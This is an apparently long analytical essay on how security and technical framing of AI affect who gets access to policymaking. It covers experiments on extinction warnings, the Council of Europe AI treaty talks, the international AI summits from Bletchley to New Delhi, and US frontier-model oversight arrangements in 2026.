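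Trusting secret information can be reasonable, because governments collect some facts that nobody else has. A classified report on a foreign army, for example, may well be more accurate than a newspaper's. But the participants also thought the "secret" paper was better reasoned, even though they read the same words under different labels. A reader can check reasoning on the page, so the label should not have affected that judgement.

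Two of the researchers warned in The New York Times in 2013, after the public learned that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls, that people who ask whether secret intelligence is worth the loss of privacy are likely to overrate the intelligence. This could be one reason why technification works, since the public has to trust experts whose evidence it can't see and may trust them more for that reason.

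These experiments don't show that officials who handle classified papers every day also overrate them. Familiarity might make them more sceptical, and the National Research Council's cleared members were not persuaded by the secret briefings on encryption. In an interview published by the University of Chicago Law School, a researcher who had studied legal challenges to national security secrecy agreed that only about 5 or 6% succeed and suggested that judges may overrate classified material too. Judges may also defer because they fear the consequences of a wrong disclosure, or because the law requires it.

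### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

AI safety campaigners may be keeping other people out of policy debates while trying to enter them themselves. Many people who work on the present harms of AI, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, have argued that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from these harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

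The objection is that attention is scarce, so a minister who spends a week on how humanity might lose control of future systems has a week less for the software that wrongly stopped someone's benefits. The person who lost the benefits can prove the harm, whereas the extinction scenario involves a good deal of speculation. Warnings about future systems may also suit AI companies by drawing attention away from the products they sell now.

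If extinction becomes the main problem, those who build and test the most advanced models seem most competent to discuss it, and a welfare claimant's lawyer is less likely to be invited. Civil society groups made a similar complaint about the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe. The article argues that both sides of this dispute overlook harms in the global South.

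Others reply that people can worry about two things at once. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether they do, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

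Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

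One result pointed towards crowding out. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. The reported p-value implies that this result is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in the second experiment is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

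Hoes said in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Some readers have gone further and taken the findings to settle the matter. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

Her wording is closer to what the evidence supports. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make members of the public care much less about biased algorithms. They did not test the effect of months of such coverage, and by 2024 many people in the control group had probably already seen some. A more important limitation is that they tested the public, while the objection is mostly about officials. A participant can give both kinds of risk the highest rating, but a committee with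 limited time has to choose its witnesses. Extinction warnings could affect whom a government invites without changing public concern about present harms, and these experiments would not detect that effect.

The high level of concern about present harms also matters to campaigners who worry about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, which gives them practical knowledge of the problem but also an interest in what the research concludes. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction may need to talk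 about the issues they are accused of crowding out.

### Testing access itself

American politicians often describe AI as a race with China. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use this security language strategically to avoid regulation. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the United States should beat China by innovating faster rather than burdening developers with European-style rules. His statement is good evidence of how politicians use the frame, but it does not show that the frame changes anyone's mind. Cruz might oppose the rules anyway and mention China because it makes his position sound better.

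Some of Schiff and Schiff's emails presented AI as a matter of competition, including with China, and legislators showed no more interest in them than in the emails about ethics. This is only weak evidence about the race frame, because a legislator might open an email about China whether they supported or opposed regulation. An experiment on the race frame would need to ask people afterwards whether they supported mandatory testing, independent oversight or a public role in decisions about AI.

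None of the experiments on AI described here tested whether a technical or security frame changes to whom officials grant access. A similar experiment on campaign donations shows that such a test is possible. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people who had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a random selection of the offices that these people were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors.

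A researcher could ask for meetings about an AI bill in the same way, presenting the bill as a matter of engineering to some offices, national security to others and civil rights to the rest. Some requests could come from a security research group and others from a tenants' union, to test whether the frame matters more for one than for the other. This would measure access to a legislator's office fairly well. The experiment would be much harder to run on an intelligence agency, which has no obligation to meet constituents and little reason to reply.

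## Text analyses and interviews on AI policy

Without experiments on access, researchers studying framing in AI policy have relied mostly on documents and interviews. Documents are plentiful and easy to compare, but they omit most of what happens before publication. Interviews with people who took part in a negotiation can fill some of the gap, though participants often disagree about what happened.

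### How American institutions describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts, including government documents, statements by scientists and technical organisations, and press articles. They labelled passages with 30 codes for subjects such as regulation or an adversary. They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added the rest after an initial reading. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

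They were looking for the difference between threat-based and risk-based language. The clearest contrast was between President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president. The table shows two of the codes as a share of each document's codings.

| Code | 2023 executive order | National Security Commission on AI |
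|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

"Risk" made up 42.24% of the codings for Biden's order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. They think the difference between the two documents may reflect the purpose of each institution. That seems right, but it makes the result less useful for studying the effects of framing. Congress had asked the commission about national security, so we would expect its report to discuss rival countries and military power at length. Here the institution probably shaped the frame, whereas securitisation theory is mostly about frames that change what institutions do.

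Another possible explanation is the president's politics, since most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had too few documents to tell whether politics explained the difference, and a 2020 order by Trump on the use of AI in federal agencies fitted the risk pattern better than the threat pattern.

Scientific and technical bodies mostly described AI as a danger to humanity, which makes their statements examples of macrosecuritisation. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based. They class three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, as risk-based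 because the scientists warned of catastrophe but asked for research and international regulation instead of emergency measures. One exception to this concern for humanity as a whole was the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China.

This finding depends a good deal on the choice of texts. The Center for AI Safety and the International Dialogues exist because their members worry about catastrophe, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks. A sample with more statements from professional computing societies might have looked different. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also do not report testing whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way.

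A more basic limit is that texts show how institutions framed AI, but not whom those institutions kept out. For example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the National Security Commission, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings and publish its records. The White House had no such duty when it drafted Biden's order. Critics therefore had a stronger legal right of access to the commission, even though its language was more threatening than the order's.

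### The Council of Europe's treaty talks

Attendance is better documented for the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. From 2019 to 2021, one of its committees studied what such a treaty might contain. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, civil society observers took part in all of that committee's meetings for two years. In 2022, a new committee began negotiating the treaty.

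At a meeting that September, the United States, which was taking part in the talks but is not a member of the Council, proposed a drafting group limited to countries that might sign. Canada and the United Kingdom supported the idea, according to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by a business organisation that observed the talks. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes the news site Euractiv as reporting that the United States made the proposal to keep countries' positions from becoming public.

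It is not clear that the committee ever agreed to the closed group. ICC reported that the committee had not formally approved the motion, but that the minutes presented it as approved. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the next meeting describes the closed group as a decision the committee had already taken.

Before that next meeting, in January 2023, six observer groups wrote to the chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it work. The six included AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Four member states supported letting them follow the drafting group more closely. Schneider replied that the earlier committee had already drawn on civil society, and that an open process did not require every discussion to be open to everyone. ICC reported that the United Kingdom and the EU then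 spoke in favour of keeping the group closed, and the other countries agreed.

Observers could still attend the full committee's meetings before and after each drafting session and propose wording there. Schneider promised to send them the new draft within a few days of each session, with reasons for the changes. On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation. At the same January meeting, the committee admitted four more organisations as observers, including the European consumer group BEUC, so access would appear to have improved if measured by the number of observers.

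Businesses were also excluded from the drafting. Meta and Microsoft attended the January meeting, but Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that private companies, like civil society groups, had to wait for the next full meeting to learn what the drafters had done. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, in *The CoE Convention on AI*, objected that countries outside the Council of Europe could help draft its treaty while civil society observers could not.

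As far as these documents show, the drafting group was closed because governments wanted to negotiate in private, not because the issue was framed as technical or as a security matter. Schneider defended private negotiation as a long-established practice, an argument that could apply equally to a treaty on fisheries.

### What the observers said about it

*Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a study by master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, draws on interviews with people from civil society groups that had taken part in the treaty talks, the making of the EU's AI Act or both. The students contacted 17 groups and interviewed representatives of six between late April and early June 2024.

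All six interviewees said opportunities to take part in the treaty talks had narrowed when the new committee took over. They learned at the full meetings what the drafters had done, and then had little time to agree on a joint response. One thought their open letters had been ineffective, but two others believed they had influenced the treaty's language on human rights. One of these two replied "If it's not broken, don't fix it" when asked how to fix the process.

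Ki and colleagues asked whether technical difficulty or institutional rules held groups back more. Technical experts were expensive to hire, and groups often relied on academics with limited time. But Ki and colleagues argue that institutions deserve more attention than they usually get. This fits the treaty talks, where knowing more about machine learning would not have got anyone into the drafting group.

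One interviewee described two "narratives" that people use to justify leaving civil society out. One presents AI as a matter of innovation and economic growth, and the other as a matter of security, which in these talks mainly meant policing and counter-terrorism. This is some of the most direct testimony that a security frame affected critics of AI policy, but it comes from one person, and the study does not trace any particular refusal to that frame. The six groups were also those that chose to reply, and they were judging their own influence.

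### National security in the final treaty

During the talks, civil society groups campaigned against exempting national security. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes a joint statement opposing blanket exemptions for AI used in defence or national security. The signatories of ARTICLE 19's open letter *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* also wanted the treaty to cover companies and governments equally.

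The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Each country can also choose to apply the treaty's obligations to companies or to address the risks from companies in another way. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was also concerned about them but still called the treaty a milestone.

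Governments would probably have insisted on the exemptions even if the drafting group had not been closed. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from the organisation's work. The EU's AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, even though civil society had other ways to influence it. Some campaigners told Ki and colleagues that they exchanged WhatsApp messages with parliamentary assistants, access that had taken years to build. One coalition persuaded the European Parliament to support a ban on mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places, but that position did not survive the closed negotiations with the EU's member governments.

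### What experts say about industry influence

All six interviewees thought pressure from companies had weakened the rules. Large technology companies have offices in Brussels and can afford to send people wherever officials are meeting. Being excluded from a drafting group therefore probably harms them less than a small charity, which may have no other way to reach the negotiators.

Kevin Wei and colleagues studied similar influence in the United States in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to put its interests ahead of the public's. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that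 officials receive. Seven thought officials deferred to people in the industry because of their status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

A technical frame could strengthen several of these channels. If officials think only the people who build AI models can understand them, they are more likely to let developers define the problem. Officials also have a harder time checking what a company tells them if the independent experts depend on that company for funding or computing power. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, and giving civil society more access to policymaking.

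The figures show how many experts mentioned each channel, and a channel mentioned by 15 experts may not be the most effective. Dür would call this a reputational measure of influence. Good access doesn't guarantee success either. The heads of leading AI companies have it, but Trump dismissed their calls for slower development.

### How the AI safety community certifies knowledge

Officials who want advice from outside the companies often turn to AI safety researchers. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how these researchers and their supporters decide what counts as knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to the study of human extinction and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

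Ahmed and colleagues studied online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities support one another. A student might learn the main arguments on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that accepts those arguments, and win a prize from a sympathetic donor. She might then take a job at an AI company or a policy institute, where her record in the community would count as evidence of expertise.

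This resembles one of Haas's epistemic communities, but the marine scientists he studied already had credentials that governments recognised, while AI safety researchers had to create some of their own. This has made the field fairly open to people without degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, never went to university. The field may be less open to people who reject its methods, since a lawyer who thinks it is meaningless to put a probability on human extinction is unlikely to win a forecasting prize.

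Most professions reward people who accept their basic assumptions, so none of this shows that the community is wrong about AI. The study also describes only part of what researchers call AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers and found much work on practical problems with current systems. They warned that treating safety and extinction as the same subject could exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways.

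### Are AI safety advocates insiders or outsiders?

Some critics think AI safety advocates have become insiders at the expense of people who work on civil rights, labour and privacy. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) drew on an early version of Ahmed and colleagues' paper to describe the safety community as a well-funded, well-connected group that increasingly set the terms of public debate. Chen is policy director at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. He also repeated the charge that warnings about extinction distract the public from the business interests of those who give them.

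Some evidence supports this view. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, paid for a programme that placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Few groups that campaign about automated hiring or welfare decisions could have afforded anything similar.

Chen worried most that the word "safety", once everyone accepted it, would limit what critics could demand. He compared AI policy with President Truman's efforts to protect Black Americans from mob violence, as the political scientist Naomi Murakawa describes them. Truman's administration spoke of a right to safety from "lawless" violence. According to Murakawa, this directed reform towards modernising the police and left little room to challenge legal violence. Chen feared that people who object to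 surveillance at work would likewise be able to ask only for better audits of the software. They might take part in the discussion and still be unable to argue that an employer should not use the system at all.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows how much definitions of "safety" can differ. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* counted discrimination as a safety problem and called for independent audits. California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in 2024, concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe by either standard and unsafe by the other. Someone whom a hiring system has treated unfairly has useful evidence about safety as the *Blueprint* defines it, while officials applying SB 1047's standard would have more reason to consult a specialist in biological weapons.

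AI safety advocates reply that they are outsiders too, and SB 1047 is probably their best example. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it alongside a youth group and an economic justice group. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. If the safety advocates' proposals had simply served the companies, three of the largest probably would not have fought this one. Anthropic, however, said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

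Advocates also argue that their warnings made AI a subject for politicians and voters instead of leaving it to engineers. In a speech at the time of the first AI summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether the danger is not also "existential" to a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images. Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's definition of safety, but the attention that extinction warnings had attracted also gave Harris an audience for it. Chen himself notes that many groups applauded Biden's executive order for dealing with housing, work and education as well as frontier models. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue by then, so it is hard to say how much the warnings added.

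People can be insiders at one institution and outsiders at another, which resolves some of this disagreement. The claim that safety advocates displaced rights groups needs different evidence. Researchers would have to show that officials who used to consult rights groups stopped doing so, or gave them less time, because of warnings about extinction.

Ki and colleagues interviewed six representatives involved in European negotiations, who would have had good reason to complain if the safety community had limited their access. They named companies, closed meetings, lack of money and security agencies as obstacles, but not the safety community. These interviews can't settle whether the safety community limits critics' access in Washington or London. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can't either, because it measured the public's concerns. Chen's worry about the narrowing of solutions remains even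 if no group lost access to the debate.

### When national security becomes an argument against safety rules

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse both AI companies and safety organisations of making decisions that belong to the public. They work at the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies. They argue that talk of extinction and of an arms race with China has let technologists decide how much risk is acceptable, including in military systems that could kill people.

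Their model of how to make such decisions comes from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate the risk and society should then decide how much to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, the same as the ordinary risks people accept in daily life. Engineers can design a system to meet a numerical limit and then test whether it does. The most demanding of the standard levels that Khlaaf and Myers West cite allows a safety system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

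AI companies have borrowed some of this field's vocabulary. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that some AI developers instead want to show that a general-purpose model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or setting a maximum probability for it. An outside critic would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise. When the military uses the model, company secrecy and military classification can each keep the critic from seeing the evidence.

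Their criticism of vague standards is persuasive, but their history is too favourable to the nuclear industry. They write that the United States largely set its safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation, although the Atomic Energy Commission and its allies in Congress made many of the early decisions in private. Starr's division of labour has the same weakness as the modest case for expertise, because experts make value judgements while estimating the risk.

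In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and racing ahead makes the country safer overall, and he doubts all three. As evidence against a lasting lead, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also quotes what companies told the American government in 2025 as it prepared a new AI plan. OpenAI argued that burdensome state laws could undermine national security, and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

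These submissions, like Cruz's statement about China, don't show that the argument changed what officials did, since the Trump administration already opposed much AI regulation. Security language can also support regulation. Biden's order cited national security dangers when it imposed reporting duties on developers. Trump cancelled those duties when he returned to office.

The effect may depend on what people name as the threat. A safety test looks like a delay if the threat is that China will build the best models first, but like protection if the threat is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that safeguards a government requires to protect its own country from such weapons could also make other countries safer. They add that many proposals, such as reporting requirements, need no security argument, because governments already impose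 similar rules on drug companies and airlines.

Companies can use both arguments at once. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and to develop the ability to assess any powerful model for national security risks.

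## The public record of who was admitted to AI policymaking, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have published a fair number of guest lists, conference programmes and committee memberships. These are better evidence of whom officials let in than written submissions, which show what companies and campaigners asked for. Governments rarely name the people they turned away, so accounts of exclusion come mostly from people who felt excluded.

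### The open letter and the Bletchley guest list

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 organisations sent him an open letter organised by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. Amnesty International and large union federations from several continents signed it. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the signatories called the summit a "closed-door event" preoccupied with remote dangers. They wanted it to address the problems of people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by one for a loan, and to include those people in the discussions.

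Some of the signatories had recently been insiders. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the government's AI Council. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the government data ethics centre's advisory board, which ministers disbanded two months before the summit. Both had expertise, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain why they joined the critics.

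Sunak defended the agenda partly on technical grounds. In a speech a week before the summit, he asked how the government could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand", and said it had put £100 million into a taskforce to test models. On this view, governments should test models before regulating them, so the people who can do the testing are the first to influence policy. He also argued that people need not lose sleep over extinction, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify the summit's focus on catastrophe.

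The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, argued that nobody had yet held in-depth international discussions devoted to frontier AI. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow agenda, since the EU was already writing rules for AI in welfare and other services. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Oliver Marsh replied that organisations worried about catastrophe already had plenty of money and attention. He pointed out that technology companies had spent €113 million a year lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. However, this comparison between companies and campaigners is better evidence of industry's advantage than of any advantage for people who worry about catastrophe.

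The British government's list of participants partly supports the complaint about exclusion. It included no trade union, but it did include the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on harm from existing systems, as well as the Center for AI Safety. The safety frame therefore did not keep out all its critics, though the list can't show how long anyone spoke or what the organisers had decided beforehand.

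Some of the groups that were admitted still objected, warning in a joint statement that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI would concentrate its power and exclude other perspectives. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, quoted the statement in the Deccan Herald in 2026, but also wrote that these few critics had visibly influenced the chair's summary of the discussions. Such a summary is not binding, however. Tennison thought Bletchley had come closer than any later summit to securing concrete commitments and bringing AI's advocates face to face with its critics. Her judgement is somewhat more credible because her organisation had attacked the summit at the time.

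### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments held three more summits in the series by early 2026.

| Summit | Main themes | Who could take part | Role of outside critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | A small invited group | A few groups joined discussions with ministers and company heads |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Invited governments, companies and experts | Little say in the agenda |
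| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI and investment | Invited delegates, with many side events | Steering committee and working groups, with restricted entry to the main summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, inclusion and wider use of AI | The general public, except on the main day | Sessions on the official programme, but little say in the agenda or declaration |

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that participation widened over the series of summits but control of the agenda did not. India did the most to widen participation. Its government set up working groups, accredited events by outside organisations and put civil society sessions on the main programme. But civil society groups could not attend on the day when the prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and company executives.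 More than 90 countries signed a declaration that endorsed cooperation between governments, companies and civil society. The declaration did not address human rights or create any way to check whether governments kept their voluntary commitments.

The New Delhi summit offers a rough test of whether the safety frame had been keeping critics out. If it had been the main barrier, critics should have gained influence as well as entry once India chose other themes. They gained entry, but Hickok and colleagues found little sign that the critics' discussions affected the official agenda or outcomes. Tennison thought the Indian government mainly wanted to attract investment and encourage people to use AI. A host seeking investment may be as unreceptive to dissent as one worried about catastrophe.

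This is a poor test because much else had changed. The summit had a different host and was far larger, and the American government had turned against the original theme. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Hickok and colleagues want civil society to have a larger role and ran a side event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, so they are not neutral judges of civil society's influence.

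Tennison's account raises the possibility that critics have less influence at events that admit more of them. A critic at a small meeting with ministers may get more done than one among thousands at a trade fair. Bletchley's focus on danger may also have given governments a reason to seek concessions from the companies, which agreed there to let governments help test new models before release. If so, the safety frame let in fewer critics but gave those few a better opportunity to press for commitments.

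Hickok and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the summits are organised. There is no permanent secretariat and no agreed procedure for taking in outside contributions, so each host starts again, and campaigners are left raising money and asking for invitations at the last minute. Companies also lack a defined role, but they can more easily afford to attend. The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026), which draws on a survey of 32 private-sector participants in international AI governance, describes companies' role as "institutionally undefined".

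### Dublin's invitation-only summit

Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2026. While chairing negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen parts of Europe's digital rules, it planned a one-day International AI Summit in Dublin for 14 October. About 1,500 people were due to attend by invitation, and the organisers did not publish the guest list.

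Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 45 speaking slots in the summit's published programme, of which 37 went to companies or business groups. Seven went to European commissioners and Irish ministers, including the prime minister. The last went to a trade unionist, whom the organisers added after unions complained in July. The unionist was to share ten minutes with an employers' group. The panel on health had speakers from four companies and none from patients' groups or health authorities. No civil society organisation or academic appeared on the programme.

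The organisers chose competitiveness as their theme and did not present AI as an emergency or an engineering problem, but the programme was still less open to critics than Bletchley's guest list had been. Dublin therefore shows that officials can leave critics out without using a technical or security frame. Ireland has a strong reason to please technology companies, since Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of its corporation tax in 2025. The unions' late addition shows that public complaint can win a place on a programme, though a small one. Their members also planned a two-day counter-summit with groups such as ARTICLE 19 and Oxfam.

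### A review framework that few people could read

In Washington, critics faced the combination of secrecy and technical complexity that had protected the early nuclear industry. Trump's June 2026 executive order gave officials until 1 August to design its voluntary reviews of frontier models. Before he signed it, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), which recommended, among other things, selecting developers for review instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model. The order instead covers individual models, chosen by the director of the NSA.

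Officials met the deadline. On 4 August they briefed a handful of companies on the framework and told them it would not be released publicly, according to Semafor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent comments on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian-language report drawing on the news site Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had yet to see the details when they arrived for the briefing.

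The White House gave only a partial explanation. According to tportal, officials wanted to share the criteria for deciding which models to cover, and the method for measuring cyber capabilities, only with the developers and researchers who needed them. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a company that knew the exact threshold might design a model to fall just below it. But the framework was also supposed to address matters such as confidentiality agreements and which "trusted partners" would get models early, and publishing those rules would not obviously help an attacker. An official told Axios only that the government would not necessarily publish unclassified material, and did not claim that the whole document was classified. When Semafor asked why the framework was private, the White House did not reply.

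People who rarely agree with one another objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" created behind closed doors. Twenty-eight organisations from the left and right wrote to Trump on 9 September. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised his efforts on AI but argued that the government should develop its framework openly and publish it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which had campaigned in the 1990s against the secrecy around encryption, helped lead the coalition.

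Smaller companies also complained, because officials had mostly left them and open-source developers out of the briefings (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). An excluded company had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing the rules, while its larger competitors could prepare. The secrecy may therefore have weakened the programme, which depends on companies choosing to join. In its defence, the White House said it was working with considerably more companies than the three best-known laboratories.

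In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), sent in August, senators asked how the administration decided that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security. The White House had still not published its AI framework by 6 October, when Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators were asking officials how much industry had influenced it.

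Security theorists would expect an issue handled by an intelligence agency to become secret, as this one did. They would be less likely to predict that the White House would admit the largest AI companies, since the governments negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty had kept both companies and campaigners out of the drafting. Technification helps to explain the difference, because officials worried about cyberattacks needed help from people who understood the models, and most of those people worked for the developers. A simpler explanation for the companies' briefing is that they made the models the government wanted to review, so it had to talk to them whatever frame it used, but this does not explain why nobody else could read the result.

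### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* reports that each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee both. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and carries no penalties.

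The auditor is the only outsider in this arrangement. The accord does not specify who may be an auditor or what they must test, and each company can choose its own auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility, because the companies avoid a government licensing system while exposing their claims to expert scrutiny. Cato also notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. Critics might therefore be able to use the accord by complaining to the FTC, but they would first need to know what the auditor had found.

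Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are deciding how AI is governed without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This is evidence that the public wants more outside scrutiny, though respondents did not have to choose between particular rules.

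Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI and advise him within 120 days. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the chairman of the FTC and a senior defence official among the vice chairs, and Vice President Vance and the defence secretary among the members. It lists two outside participants, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Trump also promised that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

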